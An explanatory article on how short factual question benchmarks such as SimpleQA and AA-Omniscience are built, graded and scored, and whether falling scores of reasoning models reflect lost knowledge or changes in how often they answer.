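# Do factual question scores measure what reasoning models know or how they answer?

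## What does a short factual question test record?

A short factual question test measures how often a language model correctly answers questions that have a single short answer, such as a name, date or number. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights. The facts a model can draw on from its weights alone are its parametric knowledge. Researchers measure that knowledge with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without search, documents or other tools.

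Some developers publish the scores in system cards, the reports on testing, capabilities and safety that they issue with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, its resistance to prompts written to defeat its safety training, and the safety of its actions for users. OpenAI's cards for several earlier models list closed-book scores under the heading "Hallucinations", the field's word for false statements that a model presents as fact.

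Many of the models in these cards are reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained to write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for successful attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. According to OpenAI's Astra card, this training teaches models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. If a reasoning model then scores lower on a closed-book test than the model before it, the score alone does not show that the training made it lose facts, partly because of how the test is marked.

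### From prompt to grade

The best-known test of this kind is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Long answers can contain dozens of claims to check, so they included only questions with a single indisputable answer that does not change over time. The topics range from science and politics to television. About a third of the answers are dates and about a quarter are people. The test's stated purpose is to find out whether models "know what they know". An ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as it could and skip those it was not confident about.

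The annotators who wrote the test kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong and a second annotator independently gave the same answer as the first. An accuracy of 40% is therefore a result on questions chosen because OpenAI's models of 2023 and 2024 had answered them incorrectly at least once, and it does not mean that a model knows 40% of facts in general.

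One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the men's World Cup of 2022. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The model under test receives the question, with no means of looking anything up, and writes a reply. A second language model, the grader, then receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a single letter that stands for one of three grades:

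- *Correct*: the reply fully contains the reference answer and contradicts it nowhere. "Wout Weghorst" passes, and so does a reply that adds the minutes of his goals.
- *Incorrect*: the reply contradicts the reference answer. "Virgil van Dijk" fails. So does a reply that names Weghorst and adds, with an expression of doubt, that van Dijk may have scored too.
- *Not attempted*: the reply does not fully give the reference answer and does not contradict it either. "I don't know" belongs here, as does advice to look the matter up.

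Expressing doubt does not lower a grade. A hedged reply counts as correct if it contains the right answer and nothing false, and a hedged wrong answer counts as incorrect, just as a confident one does. Whether a reply is graded "incorrect" or "not attempted" can depend on phrasing. When asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model that replies only "Malia" is graded "incorrect", while a model that names Malia and says it is unsure about the other daughter is graded "not attempted", although both gave the same name. An "incorrect" grade also records only that the answer was false, not whether the model believed it.

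Other tests grade answers differently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 harder, more professional questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its grader has a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. If a model says it doesn't know and then offers two candidate names, one of them right, the grader marks the reply as not attempted. Under SimpleQA's rules, the same reply would be incorrect because the wrong name contradicts the reference answer, however tentatively the model offers it.

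The instructions that come with the question also differ. Jackson and colleagues tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions that Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) prepared at Google for *SimpleQA Verified*. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, its prompt describes the exercise as "a guessing game, not a test" with no penalty for being wrong. A model that follows instructions should attempt more questions under Epoch AI's prompt than under Jackson and colleagues', even though the facts in its weights are the same.

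### What the formulas reward

Every score is calculated from three counts that add up to the total number of questions, *N*: correct answers (*c*), incorrect answers (*i*) and questions not attempted (*n*). The table applies the usual formulas to two invented models that were asked the same 1,000 questions. Model B is the newer one.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | *c* | 450 | 420 |
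| Incorrect | *i* | 350 | 180 |
| Not attempted | *n* | 200 | 400 |
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 45% | 42% |
| Attempt rate | (*c* + *i*) / *N* | 80% | 60% |
| Correct given attempted | *c* / (*c* + *i*) | 56.25% | 70% |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N* | 10 | 24 |
| F-score | 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*) | 50% | 52.5% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | *i* / *N* | 35% | 18% |
| Wrong answers, share of questions not answered correctly | *i* / (*i* + *n*) | 63.6% | 31.0% |

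Model B's accuracy is three points lower than its predecessor's, but it is better on every other measure of quality in the table. Accuracy equals the attempt rate multiplied by correct given attempted, so it can fall while the answers users receive become more reliable. Here the attempt rate drops from 80% to 60%, and the improvement in the remaining answers does not quite make up for it.

Correct given attempted has the opposite weakness, because a model could score 100% by answering one question correctly and declining the other 999. Wei and colleagues propose the F-score as a single summary number. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct given attempted, so it is low if either one is low. Haas and colleagues also use it as the main figure for SimpleQA Verified, but Epoch AI reports accuracy on the same questions, so their scores for the same model are not interchangeable.

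The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis first published it as the Omniscience Index and now calls it the Net Score. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among 36 models in the first round of AA-Omniscience.

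These measures reward different behaviour when a model is unsure. A guess can only help accuracy, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. A guess raises the expected net score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Wei and colleagues show that the F-score always favours a guess with better than even odds. More generally, the formula implies that a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score. Model A, with an F-score of 50%, would therefore benefit from any guess with a better than one-in-four chance of being right.

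Wei and colleagues describe a more general score that avoids this loophole. It gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention (a response that gives no answer) and a penalty of *p* points for an error. The net score is the case where *p* is 1. At *p* = 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero. Model B gives 30 fewer correct answers and 170 fewer wrong ones than model A, so it scores higher whenever *p* is above about 0.18, a small penalty next to the one point for a correct answer.

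These measures also rank real models differently. In the first SimpleQA results, from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined 35%. GPT-4o leads by nine points on accuracy and by about three on the F-score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads on correct given attempted, at 44.5% to 38.0%, and its net score works out to −7, against −23 for GPT-4o.

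### Two denominators for "hallucination rate"

Publishers define accuracy the same way but define the hallucination rate differently, even though they all use that name and always report it as a percentage or a fraction between 0 and 1.

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the reasoning model o3 an accuracy of 0.49 and a hallucination rate of 0.51 on SimpleQA. The older o1 has 0.47 and 0.44. The two figures cannot both leave out abstentions, because o1's would then sum to 1. They sum to 0.91, as one would expect if o1 had declined 9% of the questions and both figures were shares of all questions. The card is less clear on this point, since it describes SimpleQA as a measure of accuracy "for attempted answers" and explains the hallucination rate only as a check on how often the model hallucinated.

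Later publications confirm that OpenAI's denominator for the hallucination rate on SimpleQA is *N*, all questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defines the hallucination rate by whether the model answered the question incorrectly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.22 and a hallucination rate of 0.26 on SimpleQA for the small reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini, against 0.24 and 0.75 for its predecessor, o4-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) repeats these numbers, equates the error rate with the hallucination rate, and adds abstention rates of 52% and 1%, which bring each model's total to 100%. The two models are also a real counterpart to models A and B, since accuracy falls by 2 percentage points from the older model to the newer and wrong answers fall by 49.

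Artificial Analysis instead calculates its hallucination rate by dividing the number of incorrect answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, meaning those that were incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. The rate is meant to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon (High) as lowest, at 4%. This means the model gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it did not get right, not 4% of all questions, and mostly did not attempt the rest.

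Converted to this denominator, o4-mini's 75% on SimpleQA becomes 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 26% becomes 33%. The conversion can even reverse a comparison. Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The GPT-5 card gives gpt-5-thinking 0.55 and 0.40 on SimpleQA. Set side by side, 81% and 40% suggest that the model hallucinated twice as much on the Artificial Analysis questions. As shares of all questions the two figures are about 49% and 40%. As shares of the questions it did not get right they are 81% and 89%, and now SimpleQA looks like the worse of the two. (The questions and prompts differ too, and perhaps the reasoning effort, so none of these pairs is a clean comparison.)

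The Artificial Analysis hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose model A learned the answers to 100 of the questions it used to decline and changed in no other way. It would have 550 correct, 350 incorrect and 100 not attempted. Its wrong answers would be the same, but its hallucination rate would rise from 63.6% to 77.8% because the denominator would shrink. OpenAI's version of the rate would stay at 35%.

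In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also uses "hallucination rate" to mean the percentage of factual claims that contain an error, measured on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A single reply may make many claims, so this rate can't be converted into either of the others.

### Three explanations of a lower score

Suppose that an older model answered "Wout Weghorst" and its successor does not. There are three broad explanations.

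The fact may be missing from the successor's weights. Later training may have overwritten it, or the developer may have built the successor on a different or smaller base model that never learned it.

A model may have a fact in its weights but fail to retrieve it for a particular question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played and yet fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. It has stored something about the link between the two names but doesn't retrieve it when the question is worded that way. Calderon and colleagues stress that accuracy does not distinguish this failure from a missing fact, though the remedies differ. A missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, while a retrieval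 failure calls for better use of what the model already holds.

The model may also retrieve the answer but not give it. It may have Weghorst as its leading candidate and still reply that it does not know, because its training has made it more cautious. A reasoning model can also use up its whole output limit on intermediate reasoning and return nothing. Artificial Analysis explicitly instructs its grader to mark an empty response as not attempted. An empty response would get the same grade under SimpleQA's definition, since it neither gives nor contradicts the reference answer. The count *n* can therefore include both deliberate admissions of ignorance and answers that the model never finished.

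Different explanations can affect the three counts in the same way. A missing fact can produce "Virgil van Dijk" in a model that tends to guess and "I don't know" in a cautious one, and so can a retrieval failure. More abstentions are evidence of a change in answer behaviour, meaning how a model decides whether to answer and which answer to state, but a model that had lost facts and recognised the gaps should also abstain more.

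The difference between the two counts is also a net figure. Model B has 30 fewer correct answers than model A. It may have withheld 30 answers that model A gave, or it may have lost 130 facts and gained 100 others, which is plausible if the developer trained it on newer text. Distinguishing these cases requires a question-by-question comparison, but system cards usually report only totals.

### When a correct answer is a guess

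A model can get a correct grade by guessing. OpenAI's post on hallucination gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday and guesses "September 10". It has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and if it is, the grader marks it correct, just as it would if the model had known the date. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about three right. Luck matters more when there are few plausible answers. A model that remembered only the names of the Dutch forwards in 2022 would have a fair chance of guessing Weghorst.

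Reasoning makes the category harder to define, because a model can infer a likely answer from related facts. Calderon and colleagues found cases in which a model could not produce a fact even when the prompt included the source passage leading up to it, yet answered questions about the fact correctly after reasoning. They attribute these answers to inference from other facts or educated guessing, and consider them less reliable. They also acknowledge that their test may have missed some facts that were in the weights.

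Asking a model the same question many times can reveal some of the luck in a single grade. Wei and colleagues asked models each question 100 times, with settings that let the replies vary, and took each model's most frequent answer. In every model they tried, the more often that answer came up, the more likely it was to be right. A test that asks each question only once may give the same grade to a model that would answer "Weghorst" all 100 times and one that would answer it 20 times and name other players in the remaining 80.

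Even a consistently correct answer shows only that a model can answer the question as it was asked. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions in isolation and within more complex requests, and found systematic mismatches. For example, a model may give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it but get it wrong in an account of his life.

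Guessing alone could account for the whole difference between models A and B. Suppose that both know the same 388 answers and that a guess on any other question has a 15% chance of being right. Model A guesses on 412 questions and gets 62 right and 350 wrong, for a total of 450 correct answers. Model B guesses on only 212 and gets 32 right and 180 wrong, for a total of 420. B's accuracy is three points lower than A's, even though both know the same facts. The totals would also be the same if A knew 450 answers, B knew 420, and every guess by either model was wrong.

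## How are factual benchmarks checked?

A score shows what a model knows only if the reference answers, or labels, are correct, the grader applies its rules reliably, and the model has not trained on the answer sheet. Even then, correct answers might reflect lucky guesses or a readiness to answer as much as facts in the weights. SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience provide very different amounts of evidence on these points.

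### Where the questions come from

For SimpleQA, human annotators wrote each question and its answer, and linked to a web page that supports the answer. Wei and colleagues told them to specify the scope of the answer, so a question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met has to ask which city or which company. Each question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023.

Wei and colleagues next used ChatGPT to check the questions for faults such as missing units, and returned the faulty ones for revision. The second annotator, whose answer had to match the first annotator's, could also reject a question as ambiguous or likely to go out of date. The sources had to come from at least two different websites. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions that remained.

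Jackson and colleagues automated most of this work for AA-Omniscience. A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew the questions from official documentation and other recognised publications, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It then revised or discarded the weak ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, which tests familiarity with a web page rather than with Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard enough. They acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing may favour models of the same family.

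Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified by cutting and correcting SimpleQA. After most of the steps, they ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the remaining questions, which shows how much each step changed the same model's score.

| Step | Reason | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | Individual annotators' interests had too much weight | 3,095 | 54.3% |
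| Remove near-duplicates | 119 questions, for example, asked when Colombian municipalities were founded | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI crawlers | Respect for the publishers' choice | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | Too many dates, people and science questions | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove non-numeric questions with conflicting sources | Ambiguity, or more than one defensible answer | 1,117 | 56.1% |
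| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | Sources differed from the label by more than 5% | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range around numeric answers | Close answers had counted as wrong | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Drop the easiest questions | The repairs had made the test easier | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The three steps that dealt with conflicting sources and numeric ranges raised the F-score by 4.4 points, from 54.0% to 58.4%. Nearly half of that gain came from accepting numbers close to the reference answer. Dropping the easiest questions then lowered the score by 2.8 points. The final score is almost the same as the original only because these changes happened to offset each other.

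### Are the reference answers correct?

Wei and colleagues estimated SimpleQA's label error by giving 1,000 randomly chosen questions to a third annotator. The grader marked 944 of the answers correct and 56 incorrect. When Wei and colleagues read the 56, they found that the grader had marked 15 correct answers as incorrect. Another seven answers were incomplete, and six contradicted the source that the annotator had cited. The other 28 revealed faults in the test, which gives an error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Others had conflicting sources or two correct answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

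The sampling error on that 3% is about one percentage point either way. The larger uncertainty is that the check may have missed wrong labels. A label counted as correct whenever the third annotator agreed with it, but all three annotators may have relied on the same mistaken Wikipedia article. The estimate also assumes that the grader never passed a wrong answer.

Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions in their two steps for conflicting sources. That is 12%, far more than 3%, but it is not a second estimate of SimpleQA's label error, because a label can be right even when some source disputes it. They had also favoured questions that three models had failed, which raises the share of wrong labels. If 30 labels in 1,000 are wrong, and a model fails all 30 of those questions and 60% of the other 970, then keeping only its failures leaves 612 questions, 4.9% of them with wrong labels.

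Besides removing questions, Haas and colleagues corrected answers and links where they could, and fixed dates that were more or less precise than the question required. They do not estimate the remaining error. They report near-perfect scores when models may use tools such as search, which suggests that most reference answers match what a careful search finds. However, some of this agreement comes from the checking process itself, because they had used search-assisted models to find the conflicting sources.

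There is less evidence that the reference answers in AA-Omniscience are correct. Jackson and colleagues mention manual review, but they don't describe getting a second, independent answer to each question, and they don't publish a label-error rate. Even with good sources, GPT-5 could have misread one or written a question with more than one correct answer.

Wrong labels usually have little effect on a comparison between two models, since both are marked wrong on the same questions. If 3% of the labels are wrong and neither model matches them, a three-point gap shrinks to about 2.9 points. The effect is larger if the older model repeats the label's error and the newer model gives the true answer. If that happened on every mislabelled question, the newer model would appear three points worse, which equals the gap between models A and B in the earlier example.

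### Is the grader reliable?

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies to SimpleQA, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two, though they say this was not a formal study. The grader's error rate was somewhat higher in their check with the third annotator, where it rejected 15 correct answers out of about 959, or 1.6%.

To find the replies that were hardest to grade, Haas and colleagues ran the grader ten times on each reply, with settings that let its verdict vary, and read those on which the verdicts differed most. Some of these replies gave the correct answer and added further information. Others gave a number close to the reference answer, claimed that the information did not exist, or avoided the question without plainly declining to answer.

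Haas and colleagues revised the grader's instructions to allow a margin of about 1% for most medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, while small counts must be exact. For example, one question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. The original grader rejected 8,333, but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The new grader also ignores additional remarks and marks a list of candidate answers as not attempted unless the reply settles on one of them. Haas and colleagues do not report an error rate for the revised grader.

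For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview as the grader because it agreed with human graders more often than three alternatives, though they don't say how often. The grader was later Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. It announced changes to three other tests at the same time. Together, the changes moved most models by less than a point on its overall index, which combines several tests, and raised one model by 2.7 points. Artificial Analysis did not report the effect on AA-Omniscience separately in the announcement.

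Grading errors that depend on a model's style of writing can create a difference in scores between models that know the same facts, whereas random errors affect all models in much the same way. Several of the confusing replies that Haas and colleagues found were long or evasive, so a model could lose points just because it writes more elaborate answers than its predecessor. Regrading both models' replies with a different grader would help show whether this had happened.

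### Selecting questions that older models failed

All three tests favour questions that existing models got wrong. This leaves room for scores to rise, but it puts the models used for the selection at a disadvantage. For example, two models might each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, with 350 of those questions in common. If the test's builder keeps only the 500 questions that the older model failed, the newer model scores 30% and the older one scores zero, although neither knows more than the other.

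SimpleQA's rule is milder because it keeps a question if at least one of four responses is wrong. A question that a model answers correctly nine times out of ten therefore has a 34% chance of being kept. The rule removes about two-thirds of such questions and none of those the model can never answer.

Most of the responses that the annotators saw came from versions of GPT-4, so SimpleQA is biased against GPT-4 and, to a lesser degree, against models with similar gaps in their knowledge. If a successor scores lower than GPT-4, this bias cannot easily explain the drop, because it affects GPT-4 most. Comparisons between two later models are less clear. If the newer one shares a base model with GPT-4, it would inherit some of GPT-4's gaps, and so some of the disadvantage, while the older one might not if it has a different base model.

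Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models, to check whether the test was hard only for OpenAI's models. The Claude models scored below 50% too, so it was hard for both companies' models. The check does not measure how much the test disadvantaged OpenAI's models.

For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to select hard questions. Of 13 models tested, four had F-scores that differed significantly from their scores on the original SimpleQA. GPT-4o fell by 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.4, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. The two Claude models are later models from the developer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This pattern is what one would expect from the selection, but Haas and colleagues also changed the labels and the mix of topics, so the results don't prove that the selection caused it.

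Jackson and colleagues used models from many developers, which should spread the disadvantage more evenly. They do not publish the threshold for counting a question as hard enough.

### The October 2026 revision of AA-Omniscience

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience v1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy to tell models apart. The new set has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models now have a lower net score, which the company attributes to the change of questions rather than to a decline in the models.

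Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 300 incorrectly and declines 100. Its accuracy is 60% and its net score is 30. If the test's owner removes 200 questions that the model answered correctly, its accuracy drops to 50% and its net score to 12.5. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate stays at 75% because it leaves out correct answers. OpenAI's hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered incorrectly, rises from 30% to 37.5%.

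Removing easy questions also widens the gaps between models. If two models both answered all 200 easy questions correctly and differed by 30 correct answers on the rest, the gap in their accuracy grows from 3 to 3.75 percentage points.

Scores from the two versions therefore do not belong on the same trend line. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the original questions, 43, in the test by Jackson and colleagues. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score on v1.1, 54. Both the model and the test differ between these two results, and the two changes may well have had opposite effects on the score. To isolate the effect of the revision, Artificial Analysis also plots the old and new scores of the same models.

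### Have the answers leaked?

Developers train models on huge collections of web text, which can include published test questions and their answers. This problem, usually called contamination, is different in factual tests because a model that learned "Wout Weghorst" from the answer file has, in a sense, learned the fact. But its score no longer indicates how well it would answer similar questions that weren't in the file, which is what readers normally want to know.

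Wei and colleagues published all of SimpleQA, and Haas and colleagues published SimpleQA Verified, which draws its questions from SimpleQA. Outsiders can therefore check the labels and repeat the tests, but neither test has a private set of questions to compare with the public one.

Jackson and colleagues originally released 600 of AA-Omniscience's 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. If a developer had trained a model on the released questions, the model should do better on those than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the two sets when it launched v1.1. The correlation between public and private net scores was 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. On average, the public score was 0.2 points lower than the private score.

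This is good evidence that the models in general gained no advantage from the public questions, but weaker evidence about any single model. Because the 86 models' scores differ widely, the correlation can be high even if some models are several points off the trend line. For example, if the private scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 would still leave a typical deviation of about 3.3 points. One contaminated model could be hard to spot among deviations of that size.

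Comparing public and private scores cannot detect leaks that affect both sets equally. Artificial Analysis runs proprietary models through online interfaces, so the private questions leave the company's machines, though the reference answers need not. If someone obtained the private questions and trained a model on the answers to both sets, both scores would rise together. The comparison also cannot detect training on the documents from which GPT-5 drew the questions. Such training would raise both scores too, but most people would call it learning the facts.

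Jackson and colleagues sampled the public questions so that models would score about the same on them as on the full set. For the models they used, close agreement between the two scores is therefore little evidence about leakage. It is better evidence for models released later, unless the company matched the two sets again for v1.1.

### Do correct answers show knowledge?

Correct labels, reliable grading and secret questions would establish how many questions a model answered correctly without having seen the answers, but not what the model knows.

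*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes another closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, in which Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer. The rule is meant to restrict the test to facts that models have probably seen in training. A wrong answer is then more likely to mean that the model failed to store or retrieve the fact, though it doesn't show which. SimpleQA has no such rule but comes close to meeting it, because Wikipedia is a source for about four-fifths of its questions. AA-Omniscience doesn't have the rule either, and a model may fail a question about an obscure legal provision because the text was never in its training data.

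The evidence that questions depend mainly on recall is clearest for SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues classify only 3.7% of its questions as requiring reasoning and 7.3% as requiring several steps. Models also achieve near-perfect scores with tools, which shows that they understand the questions and can state the answers in an acceptable form. Most failures without tools must therefore come from what a model can recall or how it selects a response.

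The test does not separate those two causes. For example, Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions, and its accuracy of 19.2% does not show how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

On AA-Omniscience, accuracy rises with size among models whose weights are public. This is the main evidence that accuracy reflects stored knowledge, because larger models have more room to store facts. The hallucination rate doesn't change consistently with size, which suggests that it depends more on how developers train a model to respond. But a trend across many models cannot explain why one particular model scores lower than its predecessor.

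All three tests also present each question on its own, so they cannot detect the mismatch that ul Islam and colleagues found between questions asked alone and questions embedded in a longer request. The mismatch was systematic in that study of 600 queries. Accuracy depended on a question's position within the request, and runs of correct or incorrect answers tended to continue.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

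Any test contains only some of the questions that its builders could have asked, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. For an accuracy of *p* on *N* independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points on SimpleQA (4,326 questions), 1.8 points on AA-Omniscience v1.1 (3,000 questions) and 3.1 points on SimpleQA Verified (1,000 questions). On a sample of 100 questions, it is 9.8 points.

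These figures assume that the questions are independent. The 119 SimpleQA questions on Colombian municipalities probably are not, because a model that has learned one list of founding dates may get many of them right. They carry less information than 119 unrelated questions, so the true margin for SimpleQA is somewhat wider than the formula gives.

Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005 in the index. They presumably used a scale where a perfect score is 1, so 0.005 would be half a point on the published scale. Because a model's total barely changes when it answers the same questions again, they ran the full test only once. The repeated runs do not show how much the total would change with different questions.

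If one treats two models' results as unrelated, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is larger than for either score alone. Models A and B scored 45% and 42% on 1,000 questions, so the margin on their three-point difference would be 4.3 points. By that calculation, the difference could easily be due to chance.

But A and B answered the same questions. Where both were right or both were wrong, the question contributes nothing to the difference. Only the disagreements matter. If A alone was right on *b* questions and B alone on *d*, the difference in accuracy is (*b* − *d*) / *N*, and its 95% margin is approximately:

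1.96 × √(*b* + *d* − (*b* − *d*)² / *N*) / *N*

The same totals can then support very different conclusions:

| Only A right | Only B right | Fall in accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 3 points | ±1.1 points |
| 130 | 100 | 3 points | ±3.0 points |
| 261 | 231 | 3 points | ±4.3 points |

When all 30 disagreements favour A, B almost certainly does worse on questions of this kind. The result is borderline when 130 favour A and 100 favour B. The bottom row is roughly what we would expect if A's correct answers were unrelated to B's, and in that case the paired calculation has no advantage.

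A paired comparison also identifies the questions on which the models differ. A researcher can then check the labels for those questions, read both replies, and ask each question again, because a single grade depends partly on chance. For example, if two runs of model A disagreed on 200 questions, 100 in each direction, then 230 disagreements between A and B would be only 30 more than between the two runs of A. Most of the apparent losses and gains might then not be changes in knowledge.

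## Have factual scores fallen from one reasoning model to the next?

In results OpenAI and Anthropic have published since April 2025, a newer reasoning model typically answers more closed-book questions correctly than the model it replaces. Wrong answers have often increased too, because several of the newer models decline fewer questions. Accuracy has fallen in only a few known cases, by at most slightly more than two percentage points.

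Developers publish only total scores, so outsiders cannot compare these models question by question. The best substitute is to compare models that one developer tested together and listed in one system card, since the developer probably used the same questions, prompt and grader for all of them.

### OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5.5

In April 2025 OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and PersonQA. PersonQA contains questions about people that can be answered from publicly available facts. The table shows the published shares of correct and incorrect answers. The other columns are calculated from those two, assuming that OpenAI's hallucination rate on PersonQA is a share of all questions, as it is on SimpleQA.

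| Test | Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% | 3 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% | −2 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% | −59 |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% | 31 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% | 26 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% | −12 |

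On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated more often than o1 (33% against 16%) but was also more accurate (59% against 47%). The models differed most in how often they answered. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Its score is therefore five points lower if wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *p* points, o3 scores higher than o1 when *p* is below about 0.7.

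On SimpleQA, the change is smaller but in the same direction, with o3 giving two more correct answers and seven more wrong ones per 100 questions than o1. OpenAI says that o3 tends to make more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and that more research is needed to understand the cause. Neither test shows an overall loss of knowledge from o1 to o3, although o3 may have lost some facts while gaining others.

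The simpler explanation for o4-mini's much lower scores is its size. OpenAI expected it to do worse on PersonQA because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. OpenAI released it alongside o3 as a smaller model, so the 27-point gap between o1 and o4-mini on SimpleQA is not a decline from one generation to the next.

In August 2025, the GPT-5 card reported that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. Its accuracy was six points higher than o3's in the April card, and its rate of wrong answers was 11 points lower, but the two cards may not be directly comparable. Between them, o4-mini's figures changed from 20% correct and 79% incorrect to 24% and 75%. OpenAI may have updated the model or changed the test conditions. If the same change had raised o3's accuracy by four points, only two points of gpt-5-thinking's apparent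 gain would remain. The April card includes a warning that its figures for models already in use, such as o1, come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch.

The cards for GPT-5 and gpt-oss, both from August 2025, appear to be the last in which OpenAI published SimpleQA scores. OpenAI has since favoured measures like the share of false claims in realistic conversations, which the GPT-5 card also reported. According to a Substack post by karozieminski, the card for GPT-5.5, released in 2026, shows that the model's individual claims are correct more often than an earlier model's. Such results are closer to what users experience, but they cannot continue the series of SimpleQA scores, because they cover whatever claims a model makes rather than its answers to a fixed set of questions.

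The series can continue on AA-Omniscience, where Artificial Analysis tests the models itself. On the original 6,000 questions, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which works out to a net score of about −10. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, GPT-5.1 came second to Claude 4.1 Opus, which scored 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so GPT-5.1 must have scored between 0 and 4.8. For GPT-5.5, karozieminski quotes an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which works out to a net score of about 20.

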